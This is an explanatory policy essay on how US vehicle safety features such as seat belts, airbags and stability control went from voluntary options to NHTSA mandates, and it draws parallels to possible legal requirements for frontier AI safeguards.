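# How voluntary safety features become legal mandates, and what that predicts for AI safeguards

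## How car safety rules are made, and which AI practices are compared with them

Car makers in the United States have usually sold a safety feature for years before any law required it. Seat belts, airbags, electronic stability control, rear-view cameras and automatic emergency braking were all on sale before federal rules required them. Some features became compulsory within a few years of good evidence that they worked, while others took decades. The reasons for this difference are now relevant to artificial intelligence, because AI companies have adopted safety practices of their own and legislators have begun to require some of them. Cars offer a long record of how a voluntary practice becomes a mandate, meaning a legal requirement that every covered product or company must meet.

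### What the 1966 Act allows

Congress unanimously passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, amid rising road deaths and public anger at the car industry. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, administers the act. Its main power is to issue federal motor vehicle safety standards (FMVSS), which are numbered rules that state the performance or equipment every new vehicle must have. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, sorts most of these standards into those that help drivers avoid crashes, those that protect people during a crash, and those that help people survive afterward.

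Under the Act as amended, printed in NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2013), a standard is a minimum, and once it takes effect nobody may build for sale, sell or import a new vehicle that falls short of it. Cars already on the road are exempt, so a mandate quickly raises the new-vehicle share (the percentage of cars sold in a year that have a feature) but only slowly raises the fleet share (the percentage of all registered cars that have it). A state may keep its own standard for the same aspect of performance only if it is identical to the federal one. This is an example of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Complying with a federal standard does not protect a maker from an injury lawsuit under common law.

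Every standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable, and state its requirement in objective terms. Need is the loosest requirement, since the Act defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death or injury. Courts have argued more about practicability. *The Meaning of Practicability and the Vehicle Safety Act* (Jones, 1988), a paper by NHTSA's chief counsel, draws several principles from their decisions. The agency must consider costs as well as benefits, though Congress meant safety to come first. It must also study a rule's effect on the industry. In 1972, an appeals court faulted a standard for retreaded tires because NHTSA had not adequately examined whether it might destroy the retreading business. The agency must also consider whether motorists will accept a safety device, since it can't protect them if they refuse to use it.

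The leading authority on objectivity is the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals ruling on an early airbag rule. The court held that a compliance test must give identical results under identical conditions and be decided by instrument readings rather than opinion. The airbag rule failed this requirement because its specifications for the crash-test dummy allowed the neck to be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces recorded at the head. The court reasoned that carmakers test their own cars and face penalties if they get it wrong, so they need to know that the agency's test will agree with theirs.

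### From research to compliance date

A rule can start in three ways. NHTSA may act on its own initiative, perhaps after a study or a crash investigation. Congress may order it to act. Anyone with an interest may also petition the agency, which must grant or deny the petition within 120 days, though granting it only opens the process.

Research comes next, and it can take years. Staff measure how many deaths and injuries a feature might prevent, examine the versions that makers have developed, and work out a repeatable test. They can't get stable measurements while designs are still changing. James Owens, then NHTSA's deputy administrator, wrote that a technology must exist and be fairly mature before the agency can do any of this research.

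NHTSA then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, sometimes after an earlier notice that only asks for information. It must consider the comments that the public, companies and safety groups send, and a contested proposal can draw hundreds of thousands of them. If NHTSA changes the proposal in a way the public could not reasonably have foreseen, it must ask for comments again. The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews costs and benefits during this process. NHTSA then issues the final rule, which is binding.

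Opponents can still challenge a published rule in two ways. Under NHTSA's *Rulemaking Procedures* (2020), anyone with an interest has 45 days after publication to ask the agency to reconsider, though the request does not suspend the rule unless the administrator decides it should. The U.S. Code's *Judicial review of standards* section gives anyone harmed by the rule 59 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. For a company that has asked for reconsideration, the 59 days start only when NHTSA answers. A court may therefore judge a rule before any manufacturer has tried to comply with it.

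The last stage is lead time, the period between the final rule and the date by which everyone covered must comply. The Act sets a default of 180 days to one year, but the agency may choose another date for good cause and often does. A 2011 rule to keep people from being thrown out of side windows gave carmakers until September 2017. The agency can also extend lead time after issuing the final rule, as NHTSA did in November 2026 when it gave carmakers two more years to comply with the automatic emergency braking rule (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

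Apart from the filing deadlines, none of these steps has a fixed length. The Congressional Research Service lists technical complexity, cost, the current administration's priorities and the agency's capacity among the factors that slow a rule. That capacity has shrunk recently. NHTSA reportedly had 554 active employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024. Deadlines set by Congress can speed up a rule, but the agency has missed many of them.

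### Certification, recalls and ratings

In the United States, a carmaker certifies that each vehicle meets every applicable safety standard and attaches a permanent label stating this. Many other countries require government approval before a car goes on sale, but the United States does not. Instead, NHTSA buys a sample of new models from dealers and tests them at its own facilities, according to *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, a 2017 Congressional Research Service report. A maker whose car fails can face a recall and a fine. In 2013, the Act capped fines at $5,000 per vehicle and $35 million for a related series of violations.

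Any defect that poses an unreasonable risk can trigger a recall, even in a part that no standard covers. The maker must then notify owners and repair the fault for free. Makers start most recalls themselves. Of the 1,039 recalls in 2016, they launched 947 based only on their own findings and 92 under the influence of a NHTSA finding.

However, recalls are a poor way to spread a new feature. A recall brings a faulty car up to the condition its buyer was promised, but it doesn't add an airbag to a car designed without one. Vehicle faults also cause few crashes. A federal survey published in 2008 attributed 2.4% of accidents to vehicle failure and about 95% to driver error or road conditions.

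Ratings instead put pressure on makers by influencing buyers. NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program awards up to five stars based on crash tests and tells shoppers which models offer certain optional safety features. It places no obligations on makers, but a poor score hurts sales. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, runs its own tests and publishes the ratings. It has no legal power either, but its work can influence regulation. In December 2003, IIHS and the makers' main trade association announced a voluntary commitment on protection in front and side crashes. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that regulators cannot enforce as they would a rule. At least half of the participating companies' vehicles were to meet the side-impact criteria by September 2007, and all of them by September 2009. NHTSA proposed a tougher side-impact standard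 within six months of the announcement and issued the final rule in 2007, which it designed to build on the equipment that makers had already chosen.

### Codifying and technology-forcing rules

That side-impact rule is a codifying rule, meaning one that requires what much of the industry already does or has planned when the agency issues it. Such rules have dominated American car regulation since about 2000. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a 2017 history of the agency by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, contrasts them with the "technology forcing" that Congress had in mind in 1966, which meant compelling innovations "that manufacturers, left to their own devices, would not pursue". That definition depends on manufacturers' motives, which are hard to observe. It is easier to classify a rule by comparing it with the market on the day it is issued, and to call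 it technology-forcing if it requires performance that few or no existing products achieve.

Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, is the standard example of codification. When NHTSA wrote its rule, carmakers already fitted the system to 29% of new light vehicles and planned to reach 71% by model year 2011. Of the existing systems, 98% met the rule's technical requirements. NHTSA issued the final rule seven months after proposing it.

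In 1970 NHTSA announced that trucks and other heavy vehicles would have to stop from 60 miles per hour within 216 feet without locking their wheels. It expected manufacturers to comply by fitting antilock brakes, which were common on aircraft but rarely used on road vehicles. The industry resisted, and the agency repeatedly relaxed the distance, to 293 feet by 1976. Manufacturers still sued, and in 1978 a federal appeals court ruled for them, holding that NHTSA needed better evidence of how antilock systems performed in actual use.

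The ruling removed the main reason to produce such evidence. One American supplier had been making about 180,000 antilock units a year, but by 1984 it made only about 500. Proof eventually came from Europe, which had 1.5 million units in service, and Australia, which had 900,000 by 1991. Congress told NHTSA to try again, and the agency issued a standard in 1995. A 2009 rule brought required stopping distances close to those in the original proposal. Compliance was due between 2011 and 2013, about forty years after the agency first asked for such distances.

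The Sixth Circuit held in 1972 that NHTSA could require technology that did not yet exist, as long as it did not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business. But judges also wanted real-world evidence, which was hard to get because the agency was trying to require devices that few vehicles had, and NHTSA lost six of the ten rulemaking cases it fought between 1968 and 1978. Mashaw and Harfst argue that it learned from these losses. All eight of its major safety rules from 2003 to 2013 largely codified technology that manufacturers were already using, had promised to use or could easily adopt, and a company has little to gain from suing over a requirement it already meets.

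Whether this was a good adaptation is disputed. Owens defended waiting for mature technology, pointing out that early airbags killed or seriously injured many people, particularly women, who sat too close to the steering wheel. Mashaw and Harfst draw the opposite lesson from the airbag. They argue that deferring to the industry's timetable may well have led to avoidable deaths, and that rules that ratify existing plans may prevent few deaths that the market would not have prevented anyway. Whoever is right, forecasters can learn a good deal about how hard the fight over a mandate will be from the share of an industry that already does what it would require, or has committed to doing so.

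### Six AI practices

The AI practices compared here apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which US state laws define by the computation used to train them. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or tends to do, including whether it could help cause severe harm. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance of harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, or protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy). The list below gives six practices that could become mandates, from least to most demanding, each with an invented example.

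1. Publishing a safety framework. The developer writes down which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of capability. A company might post a policy promising to test each new model for help with biological weapons and to tighten security if the model scores above a set level.
2. Reporting incidents. The developer tells a public authority when something goes seriously wrong. If intruders copied a model's weights, the company would have to notify a state office within a fixed number of days.
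3. Third-party audit. An outside body checks whether the developer did what its framework or the law requires. An audit firm might go through test logs to confirm that the company ran every evaluation it had promised, without ever testing the model itself.
4. Independent evaluation before release. Outsiders do test the model, and they do so before the public can use it. A research group might spend three weeks trying to get an unreleased model to break into computer networks, then report what it managed.
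5. Government access before release. The developer must let a public agency examine the model in advance. Government scientists could check it against classified knowledge of nerve agents, which a private evaluator could not lawfully hold. Access of this kind need not include a power to block the release.
6. Required technical safeguards. The law itself sets a protective measure or a level of performance. It might require every frontier model on the market to have a filter that stops a stated share of requests for help in making a pathogen.

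The order is approximate, since a thorough audit could burden a company more than a brief outside test. Some of these practices also have closer parallels in car law than others. Incident reporting resembles the early-warning system that Congress ordered in 2000, under which car makers send NHTSA data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims that may point to a defect. A required safeguard with a pass mark is close to a federal safety standard. Compulsory outside testing before release has no real counterpart, because American car makers certify their own products and the government tests for compliance after sales begin. A law that required such testing for AI would go beyond what Congress has required of car makers.

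Whether a rule codifies existing practice or forces new technology also depends heavily on its wording. A duty to publish a safety framework codifies existing practice for a developer that already publishes one, but requires much more of a newcomer. A rule on blocking dangerous requests would be codifying if the leading models already met its standard and technology-forcing if none did. It would also need a test that gives the same result no matter who runs it. Such a test is harder to write for a language model than for a brake, because people keep finding new ways to talk models past their safeguards, and a filter that passes the test may fail it a few months later.

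## How long it took: dates from first sale to legal requirement

How long a safety feature waited for a law depends on when the count starts and when it stops. Five dates are worth recording for any feature:

1. First sale: the model year in which the American public could first buy a new vehicle with the feature.
2. First crash estimate: the year in which researchers published a sound estimate of its effect in real crashes.
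3. Order from Congress: the year in which a statute told NHTSA to write a rule, if one did.
4. Final rule: the year in which NHTSA published it.
5. Full compliance: the year from which every new vehicle of the kind covered had to meet the rule.

### What counts as a crash estimate

The second date is the hardest to fix. Laboratory results don't qualify, because forecasts based on them have sometimes been badly wrong. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), which reviews almost every life-saving feature that reached American cars between about 1960 and 2010, describes one such case, the frontal airbag. In 1974 NHTSA predicted that airbags would cut the risk of death by 32% for someone not wearing a belt, and in 1977 it raised the figure to 40%. The agency assumed that airbags would prevent nearly all deaths in frontal crashes at up to 35 mph, because they had protected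 dummies in barrier crashes at that speed. In 1984 two NHTSA analysts reviewed about 800 real deaths and concluded that an airbag would probably not have helped in roughly three-quarters of them. The agency halved its prediction to 20%. Once enough cars with airbags had crashed to measure the effect, it was 12%.

NHTSA got that last figure by averaging the results of two methods. The first compared drivers with front passengers in the same crash, since for some years many cars had an airbag only for the driver. In fatal crashes of cars with no airbags and both front seats occupied, 22,535 drivers and 24,168 passengers died, a ratio of 0.93. Where only the driver had an airbag, the numbers were 3,654 and 4,420, a ratio of 0.83. The passenger had no airbag in either group, so the 11% fall in the ratio measures the airbag's effect on driver deaths. The second method, which compared frontal crashes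 with other kinds, gave 13%.

Such a calculation requires data on thousands of deaths, including some in vehicles that have the feature, so it usually can't be done until the feature has been on sale for years. The dates below are the earliest that Kahane gives, except those for rear cameras and automatic braking, which are the earliest in IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019). Other researchers may have published sooner.

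### One feature, date by date

Mercedes-Benz first offered electronic stability control in the United States in 1997. NHTSA published a preliminary analysis of its crash record in September 2004. In August 2005 Congress ordered a rule on preventing rollovers, the type of crash that stability control reduces most. NHTSA issued the final rule on April 6, 2007, with a phase-in that began at 55% of vehicles for model year 2009. Every new light vehicle had to comply from September 1, 2011 (Highway Loss Data Institute, *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles*, 2024). The first estimate of stability control's effect on crashes therefore came 7 years after the first U.S. sale, the final rule after 10 and full compliance after 14.

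Even here, sources differ on the starting point. The Highway Loss Data Institute dates the feature from model year 1995, while the Congressional Research Service starts from 1998, when it first became standard equipment on one make. Depending on the starting date, the interval could as easily be 16 or 13 years as 14.

### Nine features compared

The table applies the same method to nine features, with lap belts and lap-shoulder belts in separate rows. The orders from Congress it lists come from the highway acts of 1991, 2005 and 2021, the TREAD Act of 2000 (a tire and recall law) and a law on children's safety around vehicles, signed in 2008. The Federal Register published the final rule on rear cameras in April 2014 and the one on automatic braking in May 2024. In the second-to-last column, the first number is the wait from first sale to final rule and the second is the lead time.

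| Feature | First sale | First crash estimate | Order from Congress | Final rule | Full compliance | Years | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lap belts, front seats of cars | 1956 | 1976 | None | 1967 | 1968 | 11 + 1 = 12 | Kahane |
| Lap-shoulder belts, front seats of cars | 1963 | 1976 | None | 1973 | 1973 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Kahane |
| Frontal airbags, cars | 1974 | 1992 | 1991 | 1993 | 1997 | 19 + 4 = 23 | Kahane |
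| Antilock brakes, heavy trucks | By 1975 | 2010 | 1991 | 1995 | 1999 | 20 + 4 = 24 | Kahane |
| Side airbags | 1996 | 2007 | 2005 | 2007 | 2014 | 11 + 7 = 18 | Kahane |
| Electronic stability control | 1997 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2011 | 10 + 4 = 14 | Kahane |
| Tire-pressure monitors | 1997 | None by 2015 | 2000 | 2005 | 2007 | 8 + 2 = 10 | Kahane |
| Rear cameras | 2002 | 2016 | 2008 | 2014 | 2018 | 12 + 4 = 16 | IIHS |
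| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 2016 | 2021 | 2024 | 2031 (scheduled) | 18 + 7 = 25 | IIHS |

Trucks had antilock brakes by January 1975, when the first version of the truck braking standard took effect, so many of the early sales were a response to a rule that later failed in court. Kahane dates the successful rule to 1996, when NHTSA amended the standard. The 2007 rule for side airbags added a test in which the car hits a pole. NHTSA expected carmakers to pass it by fitting side airbags, but no standard explicitly requires them. The table's date for automatic braking includes NHTSA's two-year extension of the original September 2029 deadline, and it could change again.

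The nine waits from first sale to full compliance were 10, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 23, 24 and 25 years, with a median of 16. Most of that time passed before the final rule. The median wait from first sale to final rule was 11 years (range 8 to 20), and the median lead time from final rule to full compliance was 4 years (range 0 to 7). Each figure could be off by a year because a model year begins in the previous autumn.

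Only four of the nine rules (those on frontal airbags, side airbags, stability control and automatic braking) came after the crash estimate in the table. NHTSA based the other five on other evidence. Tire-pressure monitors are the clearest example, since NHTSA had not measured their effect on crashes when Kahane wrote, seven years after they became compulsory. It had only a survey of 6,103 vehicles, which found that cars and light trucks with direct pressure sensors were 56% less likely to have a severely underinflated tire than others of the same age. NHTSA has often issued rules without good crash data, though such data may well speed up a rule.

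In the table, all seven rules issued since 1990 came 2 to 6 years after Congress ordered them, with a median of 3 years. This sequence doesn't prove that the statutes caused the rules, since Congress sometimes orders what an agency is already preparing.

### How the choice of dates changes the answer

The interval for frontal airbags depends heavily on the start date. Carmakers first put them in 1,831 cars of model years 1972 and 1973, which went to company staff and corporate fleets. The public then bought 10,281 large Buicks, Cadillacs and Oldsmobiles with optional airbags in model years 1974 and 1975. No new car offered them again until about 1985, when they returned in some Mercedes models. The table counts 23 years from the first public sale in 1974 to full compliance, but counting from 1985 would give 12.

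The end date also depends on which rule is counted. A 1984 rule required "automatic protection", which makers could provide with airbags or with belts that needed no action from the occupant. It covered all new cars from September 1989, but more than 90% of complying cars in the first two model years used automatic belts. Airbags themselves became compulsory only under a 1993 rule, which applied to cars from September 1997 and light trucks from September 1998. The airbag therefore took 4 years to become a requirement if counted from 1985 to 1989, or 24 years if counted from 1974 to 1998.

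Other features have the same problem in milder forms. Lap-shoulder belts took 10 years to become compulsory in all new cars but 18 in all light trucks, which had until September 1981. Lap belts took 5 years to reach the first state requirement, Wisconsin's 1961 rule for new cars, and 12 to reach the federal one. The count also depends on whether an early product is the same thing as the one the law later required. Some early tire-pressure monitors compared the speeds of the four wheels, since a soft tire has a smaller diameter and turns faster. They could not detect four equally soft tires, and Kahane notes that they would have failed the eventual standard.

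The choice of start and end dates depends on the purpose. A comparison between features is fair only if it defines both dates the same way for every feature, and readers can learn very little from a short interval quoted without its dates.

### Features that no rule required

The table also leaves out features that never became compulsory. Some of these reached all new cars anyway. Mercedes-Benz introduced seat belt pretensioners, which pull the belt tight at the start of a crash, in 1981. Volvo introduced load limiters, which let the belt give a little before it injures the chest, in 1995. By model year 2008 every new car and light truck had both in the front outer seats, although NHTSA had only encouraged them. Kahane reports that together they lowered the risk of death for belted front occupants of cars, minivans and car-based SUVs by about 13%, with a margin of error from 3% to 23%.

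Antilock brakes for cars went on sale in 1985. *New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market*, a Cars.com article, lists them among the features that spread fastest despite having no mandate. They later became universal because the stability control systems that carmakers install all include antilock brakes.

NHTSA has left other safety features optional. General Motors began selling cars with daytime running lights in model year 1995 and asked NHTSA in 2001 to require them on all new vehicles. The agency's study, published in 2008, found a 0.1% reduction in the relevant crashes, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and NHTSA denied the petition on June 29, 2009. That year NHTSA also found that cars with amber rear turn signals were 5.3% less likely than cars with red ones to be hit from behind while turning, but the federal standard still lets carmakers choose either color.

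Some requirements disappeared after NHTSA proposed or even issued them. In 1966, the agency considered limiting how hard a passenger's knees could strike the lower dashboard. It proposed a knee test again in 1970 but never issued a final rule, though carmakers softened their dashboards anyway. From September 1973 to October 1974, the agency required an ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up.

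Pretensioners, load limiters, car antilock brakes and daytime running lights had each been on sale for at least 31 years by 2026 without a rule that required them by name. Adding these four to the nine features in the table, and counting their waits as longer than any of the nine, raises the median from 16 years to 23. The choice of four is arbitrary, and a longer list of optional features would raise the median further. An average taken only from features that became compulsory will make mandates look faster and more certain than they are.

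### From new cars to all cars

Full compliance applies only to new vehicles. Kahane found that in 2012, when all new cars and light trucks had stability control, only 20% of the cars and 22% of the light trucks on the road had it. Americans keep their vehicles for a long time. In 2017, the Congressional Research Service reported that nearly half the cars and light trucks in use were more than 12 years old.

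*New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market* estimates that equipping the whole fleet with a new feature would take at least 24 years, even if the feature were standard on every new car from its first day. This is about 240 million registered vehicles divided by the 10 million new cars sold each year. In practice, features start as expensive options on luxury cars, so they take longer.

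Automotive Fleet's *Study Says Automotive Safety Technologies Take Average of 30 Years* (2012) summarized early estimates that the Highway Loss Data Institute published in January 2012. A feature typically took three decades from its introduction until 95% of registered vehicles were models that offered it, either as standard or as an option. The institute projected 31 years for side airbags and for antilock brakes on cars, and 34 years for stability control, which would reach 95% in 2029.

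The Highway Loss Data Institute still uses much the same approach. For its 2024 forecast, it matched a record of which features each vehicle model offered in each year to registration data for 1976 to 2023. Where a feature was optional, it used the identification numbers of vehicles built by 13 manufacturers to estimate how many buyers had chosen it. To project the future fleet, it assumed that new registrations would grow by 0.7% a year and that old vehicles would leave the road at the average rate for their age over the past 30 years, adjusted because vehicles are lasting slightly longer. It then extended each feature's past spread as far as 2050, using a regression with only calendar year and model year as inputs. The institute assumes that the future will resemble the past unless it adds a known change, as it did for the carmakers' pledge on automatic braking.

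The 2024 forecast moved stability control's date for 95% availability from 2029 to 2034, or from 34 to 39 years after the institute's starting point of 1995. Longer-lasting cars are a likely reason for the delay. Automatic braking was on an estimated 28% of registered vehicles in 2023. It should be on 51% by 2028 and 95% by 2045, which is also 39 years after its introduction. Rear cameras should be on 76% of registered vehicles by 2028, and the institute expects them to reach 95% in 2039, according to an undated Automotive Fleet report.

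These forecasts can be too high or too low. In 2019 the institute expected automatic braking to be on 24% of vehicles by 2023, but its later estimate for that year was 28%. IIHS reported in 2019 that automatic braking had spread faster since the pledge to install it, and rear cameras since the mandate requiring them, while headlights that turn with the steering, which had neither a pledge nor a mandate, were gaining about one percentage point a year. Yet a mandate for new cars doesn't make owners replace their old ones. Car antilock brakes were on course to reach 95% availability in 31 years without a mandate, and frontal airbags in 32 years with one.

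### Why hosted software differs

This last delay mostly doesn't apply to AI. Most people use frontier models over the internet, and the models run on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. A developer can add a misuse filter on those servers for every user at once, and customers can't keep using an old model there after the developer retires it. Within days or months, the share of use that a safeguard covers can therefore nearly match the share of new models that have it. Several practices that might become law, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents, are duties of the company, so they don't have to spread through products already in use.

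One exception is that developers sometimes keep old versions running for business customers whose products depend on them. A model whose weights anyone can download is a closer parallel to an old car, because its developer can't add a safeguard to copies on other people's machines or take them out of use, and those copies, unlike cars, never wear out.

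## State laws and public scandal: the seat belt

The front lap belt is the only feature in the table that American carmakers made standard before any federal agency could require it. Ford and Chrysler first offered lap belts on some 1956 models, according to Kahane. By 1964 or 1965, domestic makers were fitting them to the front seats of every new car, and a federal standard took effect in 1968. State laws explain this early adoption better than buyer demand does.

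### Whether safety sold

Ford built its 1956 advertising around a safety package called Lifeguard. Seat belts were a $9 option, and *Buckling Up*, an online exhibit from The Henry Ford museum, also lists padded dashboards, reinforced door locks, breakaway mirrors and steering wheels with recessed hubs. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), an essay in favor of rewarding AI companies for safety work, still repeats Henry Ford II's reported complaint that his executive Robert McNamara was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars.

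Ralph Nader, a lawyer who became the industry's best-known critic, rejected this account in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024), part of a history of federal road safety policy, quotes his reasons. Ford had barely changed its car from the previous year, and Chevrolet outsold Ford in other years too. Nader also said that sales figures and market surveys McNamara released in early 1957 showed that the safety features had attracted buyers. He believed that Ford dropped the campaign because executives who shared General Motors' unease about advertising safety had won an internal struggle. Neither man was neutral, since Nader was arguing a case and McNamara had championed the campaign. Still, one year's sales of two brands could not show that safety put buyers off.

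Seat belts sold poorly, even though the American Medical Association and the National Safety Council recommended them. Some owners paid to have them installed, and by 1961 carmakers were fitting every car with anchorages, the points where a belt is bolted to the car. But when Wisconsin passed its belt law, TIME's *Buckling Down* reported that most drivers would not spend a few dollars more on the belts.

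Volvo made the three-point belt, which crosses the lap and chest, standard in the front seats of its cars in Sweden in 1959 and in the United States in 1963. American makers stayed with the lap belt. When they added shoulder belts to most cars in 1968, they used a separate strap, and only about 15% to 25% of people who fastened the lap belt also fastened the strap.

### The states act first

Wisconsin's 1961 law was the first to require belts in new cars. The Wisconsin Legislature's *An Act to amend 347.48 (1) of the statutes* (1963) restates the rule that nobody could buy, sell or lease a car of model year 1962 or later at retail in the state unless it had belts for the two front seats. The amendment dealt with keeping belts in place after installation, which suggests that people had been removing some.

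Other states chose different requirements and dates. New York required only anchorages, the mounting points for belts. The North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act to Require Seat Belt Anchorages on Certain Motor Vehicles* (1961) also required only anchorages, enough for two sets of front belts, in new vehicles made or sold after July 1, 1962. The West Virginia Legislature's *Vehicles to be equipped with safety belts* (1964) required the belts themselves in cars made after January 1, 1965, and the belts had to meet the standards of the Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional association. By 1964 about half the states required either anchorages or belts.

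The domestic makers made front belts standard at about the same time. A maker that sold nationwide could have fitted belts only in cars for certain states, but belts were cheap, and fitting them to every car was simpler. The dates strongly suggest that the state laws led to the change, since buyers had shown little interest in belts and no federal rule yet applied to cars sold to the public.

Federal purchasing came too late to explain the change. In August 1964 President Johnson signed a law requiring passenger vehicles bought for government use to meet safety standards. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, published its list of 17 items on June 30, 1965, for model year 1967 vehicles. The first item, seat belt anchorages, was less than Wisconsin had required for 1962 cars. The list mattered more for other equipment, such as impact-absorbing steering columns,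 which appeared in some 1967 cars and in all cars by 1968, the year the first federal safety standards took effect.

### The turn of 1966

Road deaths were rising quickly by then. The Federal Highway Administration reports 38,091 deaths for 1961 and 47,700 for 1964, and the toll reached 50,894 in 1966. More driving explains part of this increase, but the risk per mile had also stopped falling. *Cars and Carnage* (Tedlow and Hundt, 1992), a review essay on the history of car safety, reports that deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 8.8 in 1947 to 5.2 in 1961, then rose to 5.5 over the next four years. One cause unrelated to car design was that the first baby boomers were reaching driving age.

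On March 22, 1965, Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety. Nader's book appeared on November 30 of that year. He argued that carmakers put style ahead of safety and that public campaigns blamed drivers for injuries that better cars would have prevented. In the first chapter, he attacked General Motors over the Chevrolet Corvair, a small rear-engined car that he described as prone to sudden loss of control and rollovers. The book sold modestly at first, according to Daugherty, a writer for History.com.

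Nader first testified before Congress on February 10, 1966. Soon afterward the press reported that detectives had followed him, as *Auto safety crusader Ralph Nader testifies before Congress* recounts. General Motors had hired private investigators to look for damaging information about him, and The Pop History Dig, a popular history website, describes the furor that followed. The Center for Auto Safety's *GM Apology to Ralph Nader in 1966 Senate Hearings* documents the company's apology at Ribicoff's hearings. TIME reported that Corvair sales had dropped to half their level in the same period of 1965, partly because of the publicity. Later in 1966 both houses of Congress passed the safety act with no votes against it.

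### Scandal or differing state rules

An EBSCO reference article credits the 1966 legislation largely to Nader's book. Tedlow and Hundt note a rival view that credits rising accident rates, the federal purchasing rules and new state regulation. In a stronger version of that view, differing state rules had already led carmakers to prefer a single national standard.

Scandal can't explain how the process began, because Congress had passed the purchasing law in 1964 and the hearings opened before the book came out. In August 1965 Congress also told the Commerce Department to write uniform standards for state highway safety programs, covering vehicle safety among other subjects. Front belts were standard by then. If General Motors had left Nader alone, Congress would still have faced a rising death toll and a Senate inquiry.

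But there is little sign that makers wanted a national standard before the scandal. In October 1961 John Gordon, the president of General Motors, told a safety conference that the case for federal regulation of vehicle design was "wholly unrealistic". Organizations close to the industry defended the states' authority. Nader quotes the president of IIHS, which was not yet a crash-testing body, as arguing that control of traffic safety belonged to the states. The belt laws also did not conflict much. A car with two front belts that met the engineers' standard would have satisfied Wisconsin, North Carolina and West Virginia. Makers could comply by fitting belts, and they did so without federal help.

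State laws best explain why the lap belt became standard equipment. Rising deaths brought vehicle design before Congress, and the scandal probably explains why a broad law passed so quickly and without opposition. Few legislators would have wanted to side with a company that had just apologized for investigating its critic. Differing state rules may also have made the law easier for the industry to accept. By 1965 government buyers were specifying steering columns, dashboards and brakes, and building these differently for each state would have cost far more than adding a belt.

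### What the makers gained

The Act barred states from setting differing standards, which removed that risk. Makers could design a car once and test it against one set of national rules. They also had a single agency to persuade or sue, instead of fifty legislatures.

The bar also blocked the kind of state law that had made the belt standard. After 1968, a state that wanted the three-point belt in every new car would almost certainly have had to wait for NHTSA, which required it from September 1973. States could still regulate features that no federal standard covered, and they could set higher requirements for vehicles they bought for their own use.

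The first federal belt standard came quickly because it drew heavily on the engineers' recommended practices for belts and anchorages. The government proposed it in December 1966 and issued the final rule two months later, and it took effect for cars on January 1, 1968. For front lap belts, the standard codified existing practice, since every new domestic car already had them. The makers had also added belts to the outer rear seats by model year 1967. The standard went further by requiring a belt at every seat, and shoulder belts in front wherever a dummy wearing only a lap belt could hit the frame above the windshield. Light trucks had until July 1971 to comply.

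### From installing belts to wearing them

The new standard had little immediate effect on deaths. Kahane estimates that belts saved 205 lives in 1967 and 240 in 1968. The number reached about 800 a year in the mid-1970s, as cars with three-point belts replaced older ones. It then stopped growing because fewer people were buckling up. In NHTSA's survey of drivers in 19 cities, belt use fell from 19% in 1976 to 11% in 1982. The agency had already tried to make people buckle up with its short-lived ignition interlock.

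The Act's bar on state vehicle standards did not cover driver behavior, so states could require drivers to wear belts. NHTSA's 1984 rule requiring airbags or automatic belts would lapse if enough states passed adequate belt-use laws. This gave carmakers a strong reason to support such laws, and they joined the agency and safety groups in campaigning for them. New York's law came first, in December 1984. By 1987, 29 states had belt-use laws, including the ten most populous.

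Belt use in the 19 cities tripled from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987. It rose even faster in New York, where the CDC, the federal public health agency, reported an increase from 16% before the law to 57% four months after it took effect. Deaths there fell by 19%, although people drove slightly more. NHTSA estimates that a three-point belt cuts the risk of death in a car by 45%, which implies that such a rise in use should lower deaths by about 20%. The close match is partly luck, because people who don't wear belts tend to drive less carefully and have more severe crashes.

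Kahane estimates that belts saved 823 lives nationwide in 1983 and 6,190 in 1989. These figures are the source of the common statement that belt-use laws raised the number of lives saved from about 800 a year to 6,000. Nobody can count the survivors who would otherwise have died, so Kahane works backward from the people who died while wearing belts. If belts prevent 45% of deaths, 55 deaths among people wearing them imply that 100 would have died without belts, so belts saved 45. The full model also accounts for the type of crash and the car's other equipment. This method avoids relying on survivors' reports of whether they wore belts, which became less trustworthy once people could be fined for not wearing one.

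The Congressional Research Service credits the whole increase to the laws, but that is too generous. A rough calculation from Kahane's figures gives a better idea of their share:

1. Belts saved about 5,400 more lives in 1989 than in 1983.
2. Belt use was 14% in 1983 and 46% in 1989. At 14%, belts would have saved roughly 1,900 lives in 1989, so higher use accounts for about 4,300 of the extra lives, or 80%. Most of the rest came from more driving and better belts.
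3. Some of the higher use would have happened anyway. It had risen by 3 percentage points between 1982 and 1984, as national campaigns began. At that pace it would have reached about 21% or 22% by 1989, leaving the laws with about 3,300 lives, or 60%.

The laws therefore probably produced between 60% and 80% of the increase. The true share could be lower, because some cars from model year 1987 onward had automatic belts. It could be higher, because the laws may have got reckless drivers to wear belts when campaigns had not, and a belt is more likely to save someone who crashes more often.

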